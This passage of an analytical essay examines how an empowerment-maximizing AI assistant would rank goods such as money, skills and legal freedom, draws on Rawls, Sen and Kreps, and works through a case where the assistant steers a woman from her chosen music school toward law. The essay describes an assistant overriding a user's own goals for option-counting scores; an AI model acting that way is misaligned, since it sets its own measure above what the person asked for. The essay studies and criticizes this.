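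A patient assistant could therefore recommend constant screening, exercise and caution to somebody who would rather climb mountains or practise the cello until her wrists hurt. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar trade-off for means of self-harm. Their system would provide them only if it believed the person would most probably not use them to harm herself, because the loss of future power would outweigh the temporary gain. By the same reasoning, whether it provided ropes and ice axes would depend on the odds of a fall. The prediction that an assistant would protect life and basic health is strong, but the prediction that it would optimize health endlessly is an inference and holds only if the assistant has a long horizon.

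### Knowledge, skills, free time, legal freedom and tools

The phrase "money, credentials and status" leaves out several goods that may score better than a degree and cost less.

The case for knowledge follows directly from the mathematics. If a switch turns a lamp on in the up position on half of all days and in the down position on the other half, someone who doesn't know which kind of day it is has no control over the lamp, so her channel capacity is zero. Once she knows, it is 1 bit, although the lamp and switch haven't changed. Salge and co-authors show that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment and can raise it. They also show that a certain minimum amount of knowledge gives the full benefit. Anything a person learns beyond that, such as the plots of Verdi's operas if she'll never use them, adds no empowerment. The prediction that such an assistant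 would favour knowledge is therefore strong for practical knowledge but weak for learning for its own sake.

Skills make a person more reliable at reaching ends already open to her. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a fallible person might choose among eight options, each leading to a different end. If her accuracy β is 3, she gets the end she wanted 74% of the time and scores 2.14 bits with ζ = 2. Training that raised β to 4 would increase her success rate to 89% and her score to 2.65 bits. Giving her sixteen options without the training would raise her score only to 2.39 bits. In this case, the training adds about twice as much to her score as doubling her options.

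Heitzig and Potham say they have an intuition, but no proof, that their system would teach people useful skills. This is open to doubt because their measure includes whatever a person can achieve with the assistant's help. If the assistant will always do the music school's accounts, teaching the woman bookkeeping adds nothing to her score. They acknowledge that reducing dependence would need an extra adjustment, and propose making the system assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random or even against human power. The prediction about skills therefore depends on some such adjustment.

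Whether losing a skill matters depends on how "empowerment" is defined. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI assistants, defines it non-mathematically, mainly by whether people's beliefs, value judgments and actions remain their own. In one case the paper discusses, technology changes what people do and they lose a skill, but the paper doesn't count this as a loss of empowerment.

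Free time matters because every action takes time. On Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, a creature with eight free steps can reach 145 squares, which is 7.18 bits of empowerment. If it has to stand still for four of those steps, it can reach only 41 squares, or 5.36 bits. A demanding job similarly limits what a person can do, and its salary may or may not make up for that. Free time is worth little to someone who can't do much with it, such as a prisoner, so the prediction that the assistant would favour free time is strong only for people who already have some money, health and freedom. The prediction is also an inference, since Klyubin and colleagues were writing about movement on a grid.

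Legal freedom can score higher than the credential it makes unnecessary. In the example of the four-year course, suppose a regulator recognized a qualification the woman had already earned abroad. She could then reach all sixteen ways of life within a year, and her score would rise at once to the 3.70 bits that the course would have taken four years to deliver. Help with a visa, a permit or an old criminal record could work in the same way. The prediction is strong wherever a legal barrier keeps a person from many ends, though this too is an inference from the formula.

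The published calculations are clearest for tools. Klyubin and colleagues placed a single box on their grid and recalculated the scores over five steps. If the creature could push the box and perceive where it was, its score near the box rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because it could now control the box's position as well as its own. If it could push the box but not perceive it, the score stayed at 5.93. A box that wouldn't move got in the way and lowered the score slightly. A tool therefore raises empowerment when its owner can use it and notice the results, and under those conditions the prediction that the assistant would favour it is strong.

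An assistant using the goal count and people's real abilities would thus often recommend something other than a degree. A workshop membership, a work permit or a few weeks of practical training can add options without a degree's long delay. The assistant would rank prestige for its own sake near the bottom. It would recommend a degree when that is the only way into many occupations.

### How the design changes the ranking

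A short horizon favours goods that are useful immediately, such as cash, free time, tools and permits, while a long one favours health and education, whose benefits arrive later. Klyubin and colleagues' maze shows why the horizon matters. In one step, an agent can reach two squares from the worst position and five from the best. In five steps, those numbers rise to 11 and 46, so position matters more. Over ten steps, the squares with the highest scores are mostly those with the shortest average distance to everywhere else. An assistant with a long horizon would therefore lead a person toward the centre of the maze, even if she were content near the edge.

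A longer horizon doesn't improve every position. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) calculates scores for an environment with three states. In one of them, every action has the same outcome, and that state scores zero however many steps the calculation covers. The nearest human equivalent is indefinite detention, which gives an assistant reason to value legal freedom whatever its horizon.

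The ranking also changes if the measure assumes perfect use of every option. A beginner at a piano can press any sequence of keys that a concert pianist can, so their channel capacity is the same and ten years of lessons add nothing. Practical knowledge can also go uncounted. If the assistant calculates the woman's options from its own complete knowledge of the world, the day she doesn't know how the switch works scores no lower than the day she does. Tools, permits and free time still raise the score, because they change what actions can achieve.

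### Which outcomes count as different

An assistant needs a rule for telling outcomes apart before it can count them. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a reader who can turn the page of a book with either hand. Both actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if what the reader sees and feels while turning it also matters. Klyubin and colleagues distinguish outcomes by what the agent itself perceives, so differences it can't perceive don't count. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that an agent whose calculation uses only location sensors will seek influence only over its future location.

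An assistant whose only information about its user came from her bank account, calendar and CV would be in a similar position. It could credit her only with control over her money, appointments and qualifications. Suppose it sorted incomes into eight bands but recorded her musical life only as "active" or "inactive". Full control over her income would be worth 3 bits and full control over her music 1 bit. If it distinguished eight kinds of musical life and recorded only whether her income was sufficient, the values would be reversed. This is an inference, but an assistant might favour money partly because money is easy to record in detail.

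Heitzig and Potham have taken different positions on whether to treat each single state of the world as a possible goal. In 2025, they warned against it because the resulting list of goals would behave badly when somebody refined the model and split states into finer ones. In their 2026 paper, they suggest it as an alternative, since nobody would then have to draw up a list of goals and possibly distort it. This would remove one source of distortion, but whoever decided how finely to describe each part of life would then be deciding which goods count towards the score.

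A measure that counts raw outcomes also rewards useless variety. Klyubin and colleagues describe a creature that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash had any ordinary use. In Cannell's two artificial examples, a program in a world of text could get close to the maximum score with a command that repeats whatever it types, and a robot could get a high score by standing in front of a mirror. He recommends measuring an agent's effect on the state of the world instead of on its own perceptions. That would fix the mirror problem, but it would still reward a cellar full of lamps, because switching a lamp on or off changes the state of the world.

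Each light switch adds 1 bit to channel capacity, however many options a person already has. Ignoring delays, a course that increased the ways of life within her reach from four to sixteen would add 2 bits, the same as two light switches. An assistant that maximized raw channel capacity could therefore increase it far more cheaply by filling her house with gadgets than by sending her to university.

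The goal count has the same weakness if its list of ends includes every combination. If "school open, lamp on" and "school open, lamp off" are separate ends, control of the lamp also adds 1 bit to this measure. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis of a robot with a pause button, being able to use the button adds exactly 1 bit to the person's power, whatever else she can do. An assistant would push people toward money and degrees rather than lamps only if somebody had already limited the list to things people might plausibly want.

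## Are these goods equally useful for every way of living?

Philosophers argued over a similar list of goods in the 1970s. John Rawls started the argument with *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), which asks how a society should share out its benefits when its members disagree about what makes a life good. To tell who was better off without taking sides in that disagreement, he compared people's shares of what he called primary goods.

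### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls defines primary goods as "things that every rational man is presumed to want" (quoted in Amartya Sen's *Equality of What?*, 1979). In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, 1982), Rawls sorts them into five groups and gives a reason for each.

| Primary good | Why Rawls thinks people need it |
|---|---|
| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and association | To form and revise an idea of a good life, and to develop a sense of justice |
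| Freedom of movement and choice of occupation | To pursue their ends, and to act on a decision to change them |
| The powers of positions of responsibility | To use their capacities for self-government and social life |
| Income and wealth | To achieve a wide range of ends, directly or indirectly |
| The social bases of self-respect | To have a lively sense of their own worth and pursue their ends with confidence |

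Rawls left health off his list because he included only goods that social institutions distribute. Otherwise, the list overlaps a good deal with the convergent goods that Bostrom and Cannell describe.

Primary goods matter to Rawls's theory because of a thought experiment in which representatives must agree on principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the veil hides from them all knowledge of their personal characteristics and of their own ideas of a good life. Since they can't choose principles to suit ends they don't know, Rawls assumes that they want more primary goods rather than fewer. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then allow economic inequalities only if the better positions were open to all and the inequalities did the most good for the people with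 the least.

An assistant that does not infer a person's goals is in much the same position as these representatives, and it falls back on similar goods.

### The neutrality objection

In 1973, Thomas Nagel, in "Rawls on Justice", and Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, objected that primary goods help some ways of living more than others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

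1. The representatives choose principles of justice without knowing anyone's idea of a good life.
2. They choose by asking which principles would give people more primary goods.
3. This is fair to people with different ideas of a good life only if the goods are about equally useful to all of them.
4. Primary goods are more useful for plans that an individual can pursue alone than for lives that depend on a certain kind of community or on having little wealth.
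5. The choice therefore favours people with individual plans.

In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Kis also recognizes that Rawls needs the third premise. Kis argues that these goods must be neutral if everyone behind the veil is to prefer more of them to less.

Nagel mainly addresses the fourth premise. He grants that primary goods advance many different individual plans, though they advance some plans more efficiently than others, but he argues that they are less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a particular type of society or under particular economic relations. Schwartz questions whether everybody should want more of these goods. Her example is a socialist who finds fulfilment in work and believes that more than a modest amount of wealth would damage that life.

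Rawls had already considered people who don't want more wealth for religious or other reasons. He pointed out that nobody would force them to accept a larger share, so it was still rational for the representatives to ask for one. That answer is good enough for someone who merely has no use for money, but not for someone whose way of life suffers when everybody else gets more.

### A monk, a farmer and an entrepreneur

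Everything on Rawls's list helps an entrepreneur who wants to build a chain of bakeries. Money doesn't stop being useful to her at any obvious point, since the tenth shop needs ovens just as the first one did.

A monk's vow of poverty forbids him a personal income. But he depends heavily on freedom of conscience and association, because a government that respected neither could close the monastery. Free choice of occupation also lets him join, and leave if he loses his faith. He still relies on wealth that belongs to the monastery, which needs a sound roof, some land and enough money for medicine.

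Suppose a farmer grows food for his family in the valley where he grew up and wants to stay there. Legal title to his land matters a great deal to him, and so does a vote on whether to build a dam upstream. Savings would get the family through a failed harvest, but more money than that would do little for him, and he will never use his freedom to move to the city.

His neighbours might use theirs, though. Suppose twelve households clear the valley's irrigation channel every spring, and the work takes at least ten of them. The government raises everybody's income and makes it easier to find jobs elsewhere, and three households leave. The farmer now has more primary goods than before, but the nine remaining households can't keep the channel open, so he can no longer farm as he did, even if he refuses his own share of the money.

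Nagel and Schwartz are therefore right about income and wealth, which do far more for the entrepreneur than for the monk. Their argument is weaker for the basic liberties, which the monk needs at least as much as the entrepreneur does. The farmer is the hardest case for Rawls, because the neighbours' freedom to leave harms the farmer's way of life as much as their money does. Whole peoples can face the same problem. *Liberalism, Primary Goods* discusses Quebecois and aboriginal peoples in Canada who want their cultures to survive, and notes that Rawls doesn't allow a liberal state to make preserving a culture one of its goals.

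### Rawls's replies

In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls answered that wealth means command over resources in general, which individuals need, and so do associations such as churches and monasteries. He also argued that just institutions must be fair to people but needn't give every way of living an equal chance of success. He thought that if a way of living can't keep its followers when everyone is free and tolerant, we should ask whether to regret losing it.

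This is a harsh thing to tell the farmer. The three households may have loved the valley and left only because wages in the city were much higher, so their departure is weak evidence that life in the valley wasn't worth preserving.

Rawls acknowledged that his theory assumes a particular view of what people are like. In *A Kantian Conception of Equality* (1975), he wrote that to accept principles of justice is also to accept "an ideal of the person". In his 1982 essay, that ideal is a citizen with a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of the good. Primary goods are what citizens need to exercise those capacities and pursue their various ends.

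He admits in the same essay that his book was ambiguous about whether the list rested on social facts alone or on a view of the person. He now says that facts about social life matter only in light of that view of the person. We can't identify primary goods by surveying the ends people usually share and asking what helps achieve those ends, because people may share few ends or none.

Rawls later stopped defending his list of primary goods on the grounds that they serve nearly everyone's goals, so designers of an assistant can't cite it as evidence that money does. His later position differs greatly from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which is a factual claim.

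Rawls also denies that primary goods measure how well a life is going. They don't measure happiness or how far people achieve their aims, so in his theory a monk with no income may be flourishing.

Rawls's remaining reply is that people are responsible for their ends. He imagines two people with the same income, one satisfied with milk, bread and beans and the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He argues that people help to shape their own tastes, so it would be unfair to give less to those who adapted their tastes to the income they could expect in order to give more to those who didn't. He describes this as a division of responsibility, in which society secures the liberties, the opportunities and a fair share of the other goods, and citizens fit their aims to what they can reasonably expect to have.

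This argument works well against the example of the wine lover but less well against Nagel's objection. The monk isn't asking for a larger share of anything. The farmer wants enough neighbours to clear a channel, and learning to like cheaper food wouldn't provide them.

### Sen's objection: what goods do for people

Sen accepts that a theory of justice shouldn't simply add up satisfaction, but he thinks Rawls was wrong to measure advantage by goods instead. Goods matter because of what they do for people, he argues, and the same goods help some people more than others. He calls it "fetishism" to treat the goods themselves as the advantage.

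His main example is a man with a physical disability who gets less satisfaction than other people from any given income, and less from each addition to it. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total satisfaction, would therefore give him less money than other people. Rawls's principle for economic inequalities would give him neither more nor less because of the disability. A rule that tried to equalize satisfaction would give him more, but only if he was unhappy. If he has a jolly disposition, or "his heart leaps up whenever he sees a rainbow in the sky", this rule gives him nothing extra, even though he still can't get about.

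Suppose two neighbours each have £10,000 a year to spend. One walks to work. The other uses a wheelchair and has to spend £7,000 on an adapted car to reach the same job, which leaves him £3,000 for everything else.

Rawls had defended leaving out such hard cases, arguing that they "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replies that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argues that the problem extends beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with health, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and even body size. Rawls partly concedes the point in his 1982 essay. He assumes that all citizens have capacities within a normal range and sets special medical needs aside, but says in a footnote that Sen's approach may be an essential complement to primary goods in dealing with those needs.

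Sen proposes looking at basic capabilities instead of goods. These are a person's abilities to do basic things, such as moving about, getting enough nourishment, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. In his later work, he called the things a person does and is "functionings", which Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes as a combination of "beings and actions". A capability is the real opportunity to achieve them. Sen illustrated the difference with fasting. A fasting monk may be as hungry as a farmer whose crop has failed, but the monk could eat. The London Review of Books' *Freer than others* reports that Sen came to see equality of freedom as the most basic kind of equality, with primary goods as means to it.

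The capability approach accounts better than Rawls's list does for differences in what people can do with the same goods. But it needs a way to weigh one capability against another, such as being able to travel against being able to take part in village life. Sen concedes that this is a serious problem and that the weights will depend on the society. He presents basic capabilities as a partial guide to equality and doesn't claim that they cover all of morality.

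### What carries over to an assistant

Rawls defends primary goods only as a way to judge a society's main institutions. In a 1982 essay, he says it is "another matter entirely" whether they suit other cases. He observes that people choose birthday presents from intimate knowledge of what the other person wants. Doctors consider what would restore a patient to health, and teachers may consider how hard a student has tried. When an assistant advises one woman about her career, its job is much closer to these than to designing a tax system.

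The order of events also differs. In Rawls's theory, the ignorance ends before anyone has to decide how to live. Institutions provide the goods, and then each citizen, who knows what she wants, decides how to use them. The woman who wants a music school can spend her share on leasing the old chapel. An assistant that recommends accountancy takes part in her decision about how to live while still ignoring what she wants. The qualification would also take her years of study. She can reject the advice, just as the monk can refuse money, but that does little to justify it.

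Rawls set people's particular ends aside for a practical reason. Citizens with conflicting ideas of a good life can't agree on how to compare their happiness, so a society needs some other measure that everyone can accept and check. An assistant with a single user doesn't need anyone else to accept its measure, so it can ask her what she wants.

Rawls holds people responsible for their ends because they can form and revise those ends. This gives a state a reason not to pay for everyone's expensive tastes, but it gives an adviser such as the AI assistant no reason to disregard the ends a person has formed.

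His defence does apply when an assistant has to divide scarce things among several people. The scheduling assistant that kept reserving meeting rooms for one manager was in effect dividing up rooms that colleagues also had plans for. Fair shares would be a sensible rule there, even if the manager was very upset about not getting the corner room.

Sen's objection carries over more easily. Rawls writes a person's index of primary goods as

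g = f(x, p)

where x lists the goods she holds and p lists the characteristics of a citizen, which are the same for everyone. He contrasts this with a measure of overall satisfaction,

w = u(x, y)

where y lists everything about the particular person that affects her satisfaction, including her abilities and desires. Sen's complaint is that p hides differences in what people can do with the same goods. An assistant that judged people by their bank balances would make the same mistake. The goal count largely avoids it, because two neighbours with the same £10,000 score differently if the money opens more ways of life to one than to the other. But it still leaves out the desires in y.

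Sen's cheerful man also shows why an assistant shouldn't treat contentment as proof that nothing is missing. In their introduction to the 1982 collection, Sen and Williams add that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may not think to desire it because of inexperience or social conditioning. The farmer may want to stay in his valley partly because he has never seen anywhere else. This is the best argument in the debate for widening people's options without waiting for them to ask, but it only supports showing him other ways of living and letting him decide, not moving him to whichever life leaves the most options open.

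Rawls also worries about ranking everybody's situation on one scale. He takes his example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described a function like u that all citizens would share and found its implications for individuality unsettling. Rawls argues that people who lived by such a ranking would be "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty for a higher place. The goal count wouldn't push people to change their desires, but somebody who always chose the option with the highest count would act much like a bare person, as the farmer would by leaving for the city as soon as life there scored higher.

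## When does this advice cost a person their own goal?

A woman we'll call Ana wants to run the village music school. The retiring teacher has offered her his pupils and his lease on the old chapel, but he wants an answer this summer. Her alternative is to spend the next ten years studying law and establishing herself in the profession.

Suppose the assistant's list has ten possible goals. If Ana takes over the school now, she is certain to achieve either of two, running the school or conducting the village choir, whichever she pursues. She could not reach the other eight, which are professional goals such as becoming a judge, sitting in parliament or running a large charity. If she went into law, she would have a 0.8 chance of achieving whichever of those eight she pursued. After the ten years, she would still have a 0.4 chance of running the school, but she could not conduct the choir because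 it would have found another conductor.

| End | Chance if she takes the school now | Chance if she studies law |
|---|---|---|
| Running the music school | 1 | 0.4 |
| Conducting the choir | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the eight professional ends | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the ten chances | 2 | 6.8 |
| Goal count with ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 2.77 bits |

The assistant recommends law, which scores 1.77 bits higher than the school. The advice is the same if ζ is 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, because law's score drops only to 2.40 bits and the school's stays at 1. But if the school is the only thing Ana wants, following this advice cuts her chance of getting it from 1 to 0.4, even though her score rises.

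The assistant's advice also depends on how the list is worded. If a single entry, "a professional career", replaced the eight professional ends, law's chances would add up to 1.2, giving it a score of 0.26 bits, and the assistant would tell her to take the school.

### What the assistant would need to believe about her

Now give the assistant a goal prior. It thinks there is a probability p that Ana wants the school, and it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine ends. Heitzig and Potham suggest this kind of weighting for an assistant that forms beliefs about people's goals. With ζ = 1, Ana's chance of getting what she wants is

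if she takes the school: p + (1 − p)/9

if she studies law: 0.4p + 6.4(1 − p)/9

In the first line, Ana is certain to succeed if she wants the school. If she wants something else, there is a one in nine chance that it is the choir, the only other goal the school leaves open. In the second line, 0.4 is her chance of getting back to the school after law, and 6.4 is the sum of her chances of reaching the eight professional goals, 0.8 each.

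The two lines are equal when p is 0.5, and either choice then gives Ana a 56% chance of getting what she wants. Above that, the school is the better advice. If she wants the school, choosing law lowers her chance of getting it by 0.6. If she wants one of the other nine goals, law raises her average chance by 0.6, from 0.11 to 0.71. Since these two changes happen to be the same size in this example, the better advice is whichever suits the likelier case.

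The least certain of these figures is the 0.4. Call it s, for the chance that the school survives the detour. The threshold is then

p = 0.6/(1.6 − s)

The numerator, 0.6, is her average gain from choosing law if she wants something other than the school. The denominator is that gain plus 1 − s, her loss from choosing law if she wants the school.

| Chance s that she can still run the school after law | School is the better advice once p exceeds |
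|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | never |

In the first row, an assistant that puts the chance of her wanting the school at one in three should still recommend law, even if ten years of law would make the school impossible. In the last row, law only takes up her time, which this calculation ignores.

Other choices also affect the threshold. The formula gives success at every end equal weight. If running the school would mean twice as much to Ana as any other end, the threshold at s = 0.4 would fall from 0.5 to a third. An assistant that kept ζ at 2 would switch to the school at about 0.35, because everything law offers is uncertain.

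The last choice is how to spread the remaining probability. Spreading it evenly over nine ends puts eight ninths of it on professional ones, only because the list has eight of them. Suppose instead that if Ana doesn't want the school, she is equally likely to want the choir or a professional career. In that case, law gives her an average chance of 0.4 and the school gives her 0.5, so the school is better advice whatever p is.

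### If she is undecided

The original recommendation can be sensible for someone who has no idea what she wants. Imagine a hundred people in Ana's position, ten for each goal on the list. If all of them study law, 68 get what they want, compared with only 20 if all of them take over a music school.

The 68 successes are spread unevenly. Of the ten people who wanted a school, four get one after the detour, though all ten could have had one at the start. None of the ten who wanted to conduct a choir get to do so. So law keeps 16 people from a goal they could have been sure of reaching, and it lets 64 people reach a goal they would otherwise have missed. The guarantee in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has the same limitation, since it applies to an average over uniformly spread goals. If the hundred people already know what they want, an assistant that asks them can send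 each one the right way, and 84 succeed.

The economist David Kreps worked out what open options are worth to a person who doesn't yet know. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people choosing between menus, where a menu is a set of things from which they will later pick one. He assumed that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu contained in it, and he allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. He proved that somebody who chooses in this way, given some further conditions, behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu is

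the sum, over every taste she may come to have, of the value of the best item on the menu by that taste

Suppose the teacher and the law school both agree to wait a year. Ana spends the year helping with lessons and learns which of the ten ends she wants. If p is 0.5, waiting gives her a 91% chance of getting it, compared with 56% for either course if she has to choose this summer. If she already knows that she wants the school, waiting adds nothing, because her best option is the same with or without law.

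Kreps's formula looks a lot like the sum inside the goal count, but Kreps infers the possible tastes from the person's own choices between menus, while the designer of an assistant supplies the list of ends. If Ana would give up nothing to keep the eight professions open, Kreps's formula gives them no value beyond what the school already offers, but the goal count still gives law 6.4 for them. Kreps's assumption about larger menus doesn't favour law either, because neither course includes everything the other offers.

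An assistant could only partly learn p by watching how much Ana pays to keep law open. Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that the standard versions of Kreps's theory can't separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters. Ana might pay to keep her place at law school because she thinks she will probably want it, or because she thinks she probably won't want it but would be miserable without it if she did. The choice between teaching and law depends on likelihood multiplied by importance, so the assistant could give sound advice this summer without separating them. But if Ana came home delighted from a week of teaching, the assistant would have new evidence about which taste she will have, and to use that evidence it would need to know how much of its old estimate was likelihood. Sadowski's solution lets a person's choices between menus depend on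 objective states of the world, which gives an observer more information.

People sometimes prefer to have fewer options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's theory to people who prefer commitment in some circumstances. Ana, for example, might want the law school to withdraw its offer because she expects a lawyer's salary to tempt her during her first bad winter at the school. A goal count could reflect that temptation if its model of her behaviour included giving in. But with all ten ends weighted equally, losing eight professional ends would far outweigh a better chance of staying at the school, so the assistant would try to keep the offer open.

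### If she is mistaken

The law advice can also be right for someone who is sure she wants the school. In the formula, p is the probability that the school is what she ultimately wants, which may be lower than her confidence. For example, she may love playing the piano but not know how much of a teacher's week is spent sending invoices and dealing with parents.

Ahn and Sarver build on Kreps's work by looking at both what menu a person chooses and what she later picks from it. If she anticipates her tastes correctly, her choice of menu is consistent with her later picks. They also describe a person who completely overlooks some tastes that she later turns out to have. She would undervalue a menu that served those tastes. If Ana has never considered that she might want to leave the village, she will see no point in a qualification that would let her.

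Suppose the assistant had good evidence that only 40% of people who felt as sure as Ana still wanted to run a school after trying it for a year. With s at 0.4, the threshold is 0.5, so law would be the better advice of the two if nothing else were known about her. But the evidence has to be about people like her. Anyone could be wrong about what they want, including people who are sure they want to be lawyers, so an assistant that relied on that possibility alone could override anybody.

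Ana may also know exactly what she wants and be wrong about her prospects. Perhaps the village has too few children, so the school would have only a 0.5 chance of surviving if she took it over now. Perhaps a lawyer's savings would keep it open through lean years, so her chance after the detour is still 0.4. If she wants the school, going into law first would then lower her chance by only 0.1, and p would have to exceed 0.86 before the school became the better advice. An assistant can help here by showing her the enrolment figures, without questioning her wishes.

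### Would the school still be possible after ten years?

The number s combines at least two probabilities, that the opportunity will be there in ten years and that Ana will leave the law to take it. If the chapel has an 80% chance of being available and she has a 50% chance of leaving, then s is 0.4. If only one lawyer in ten in her position would leave, s is 0.08 and the threshold falls to 0.39. If nine in ten would, s is 0.72 and the threshold rises to 0.68. The chapel's availability depends on the building and its owner, while Ana's chance of leaving depends on how people behave. There is some evidence on how people treat options they could lose.

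In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested this with a computer game. Each player saw three doors and had 100 clicks. Clicking on a door opened a room but paid nothing, and each click inside the room paid a random amount that averaged 3 cents. The doors stayed available throughout for some players, but for the others, every click shrank the two doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of their original width. Visiting a door restored it to full size, but a door left unvisited for 15 clicks disappeared permanently.

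All three rooms paid the same on average, so the most profitable plan was to pick one and stay there. In the first experiment, which had 157 players, those with permanent doors switched rooms 7.47 times on average and gave up 8% of the possible profit. Those with shrinking doors switched 16.70 times and gave up 14%. Shin and Ariely caution that this doesn't yet show a mistake, because players had to visit the rooms to find out what each one paid.

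Their second experiment, with 105 players, tested that explanation. Some players practised on the same rooms first, and others learned in advance that all three had the same average. Both groups switched less than players without this help, but the gap between shrinking and permanent doors didn't narrow significantly. Players with shrinking doors were also more likely to visit a room, click once and go straight back, spending three clicks to see once more what the room paid. In the third experiment, 86 players practised first, and some of them also paid a fee of 3 cents for every switch, which doubled the cost of switching. Across the experiment, players still switched 13.26 times on average when doors were shrinking and 5.36 times when they weren't.

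The fourth experiment is the most directly relevant to Kreps. Shin and Ariely wanted to know whether players valued having a choice later or just disliked seeing a door disappear. They let some of the 91 players bring back a vanished door by clicking a box, either free or for a known fee. The rooms' averages also now differed slightly, at 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents.

| Condition | Average number of switches |
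|---|---|
| Doors stay available | 6.06 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.76 |
| Doors vanish, free to bring back | 10.38 |
| Doors vanish, 6 cents to bring back | 13.00 |
| Doors vanish, 30 cents to bring back | 12.12 |

In Shin and Ariely's game, when players can bring a door back for free, they lose no future choice when it disappears. Players who cared only about flexibility should have behaved as if the doors were permanent, but they switched far more often than that. The size of the fee also made no significant difference. Shin and Ariely conclude that loss aversion played a larger role than a desire for flexibility, at least in this game.

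This result suggests caution in inferring people's tastes from the options they pay to keep. The players who rescued doors were all playing for money, and some of them could have had any door back for free. Kreps's explanation for keeping options open, that people are unsure what they will want later, is therefore unlikely to apply to them. If Ana can't bear to turn down her place at law school, that may be weak evidence that she will ever want to be a lawyer.

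The stakes were small, since staying in one room throughout the first game would have earned about three dollars. A later experiment suggests that the effect weakens when one option is clearly better. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When doors could vanish and all of them paid the same on average, people typically kept four to six from vanishing until the end. When the doors paid an average of 1, 3 or 5 points, with three doors at each level, people typically kept one to three. Each condition had only eight people, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, the result suggests that somebody who plainly values the school above everything else may find it easier to let law go than the first set of players found it to let a door go.

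The experiments don't measure s, and it isn't obvious whether they suggest a higher or lower value. A lawyer who dislikes losing options might keep the school within reach by teaching on Saturdays, but the same dislike would make it harder to leave the law and lose eight professional options. The implication for the assistant is clearer. If people already give up too much to keep options open, an assistant that urges them to keep more open will often make that mistake worse.

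### Do people come back from careers that keep options open?

In a 2017 essay in the *Harvard Crimson*, Mihir Desai, who teaches finance at Harvard, describes students who say they want to "maximize optionality". The phrase comes from financial options, which give their owner the right to do something without any obligation to do it. His typical example is a student who goes from Yale to McKinsey, then to Harvard Business School, Goldman Sachs and Blackstone. Each step is meant to make a later risk easier to take, but Desai thinks many of these students never take it. He argues that acquiring safety nets becomes a habit, and that a well-paid job among clever colleagues is too comfortable to leave.

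He writes that for every person whose dream such a career fulfils, ten would-be entrepreneurs, artists and restaurateurs get trapped. The ratio is rhetorical, and he offers no count to support it. Even if it were accurate, we couldn't estimate s from it, because it covers only people who stayed, whether they are happy or sorry that they did. We would also need to know how many left.

Desai also says that these people may have been deeply averse to risk all along and wanted to keep their options open, which would undermine his own example. In that case, the prestigious career didn't keep them from their goal. An outsider would struggle to distinguish a consultant who feels trapped and still wants to open a restaurant from a contented one who once talked about it. He adds that people who collect options often end up happier than others he meets, who are waiting for one big payday before they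 start what they really want to do. His advice to pursue a dream directly is for people whose dreams are apparent to them. The formula leads to the same advice for them, because their p is high.

His other claim is that the years spent on a detour change a person. This is a problem for the whole calculation, because Kreps's formula uses the same set of possible tastes for every menu and so can't account for a menu that creates the taste it then satisfies. Suppose Ana spends ten years in law and comes to love it. The advice was excellent by her later standards but failed by the ones she had when she asked for it. An assistant that counted this as a success could justify any detour long enough to change the person. Counting it as a failure seems right if she came with a settled aim, but less clearly so if she was undecided, since finding something to love was then part of what she hoped for.

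80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, used to tell readers to concentrate on "transferable career capital", meaning broadly applicable skills, credentials and connections. It recommended jobs such as consulting as one way to get them. *What you should know about our updated career guide* explains that the 2023 edition changed this advice because the organization came to think it could lead people to neglect experience that the most valuable jobs call for, such as studying synthetic biology. The new advice is to get good at something useful that suits you, and to have concrete back-up plans instead of relying on general transferability.

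For Ana, this would mean learning to run a music school and knowing what she would do if it closed. One specific fallback, such as teaching piano in the nearest town, might protect her and take far less time than ten years in law. That fallback would raise the goal count only slightly, because it adds just one goal to the list.

However, the revision is a change of emphasis. The same update says that more transferability is better, all else being equal, and that consulting is still the best choice for some people. 80,000 Hours also says, in the introduction to a series on building skills, that young people should put career capital first in most cases, because neglecting it can mean giving up a lot of impact later for a little now. *The career and the community* (2019) argues against the turn towards specific skills, on the grounds that people often become influential less through particular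 skills than through their career capital more broadly.

Timing also matters. 80,000 Hours (2026) advises weighing how far along you are in your career against the urgency of the risks you want to reduce. A graduate who waits ten years may have far more influence, but by then it may be too late to help with the problem. Ana faces a sharper trade-off because the teacher is retiring whether or not she is ready.

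80,000 Hours judges careers by how much good they do for the world, and a village music school might not score well on that measure. Its experience is still relevant because its readers, like Ana, already know roughly what they want to achieve. Its advisers came to think that general preparation was often a worse route to such a goal than they had supposed. This is informed opinion about which first steps help, and it doesn't measure what share of people who start with general preparation later return to their goal.

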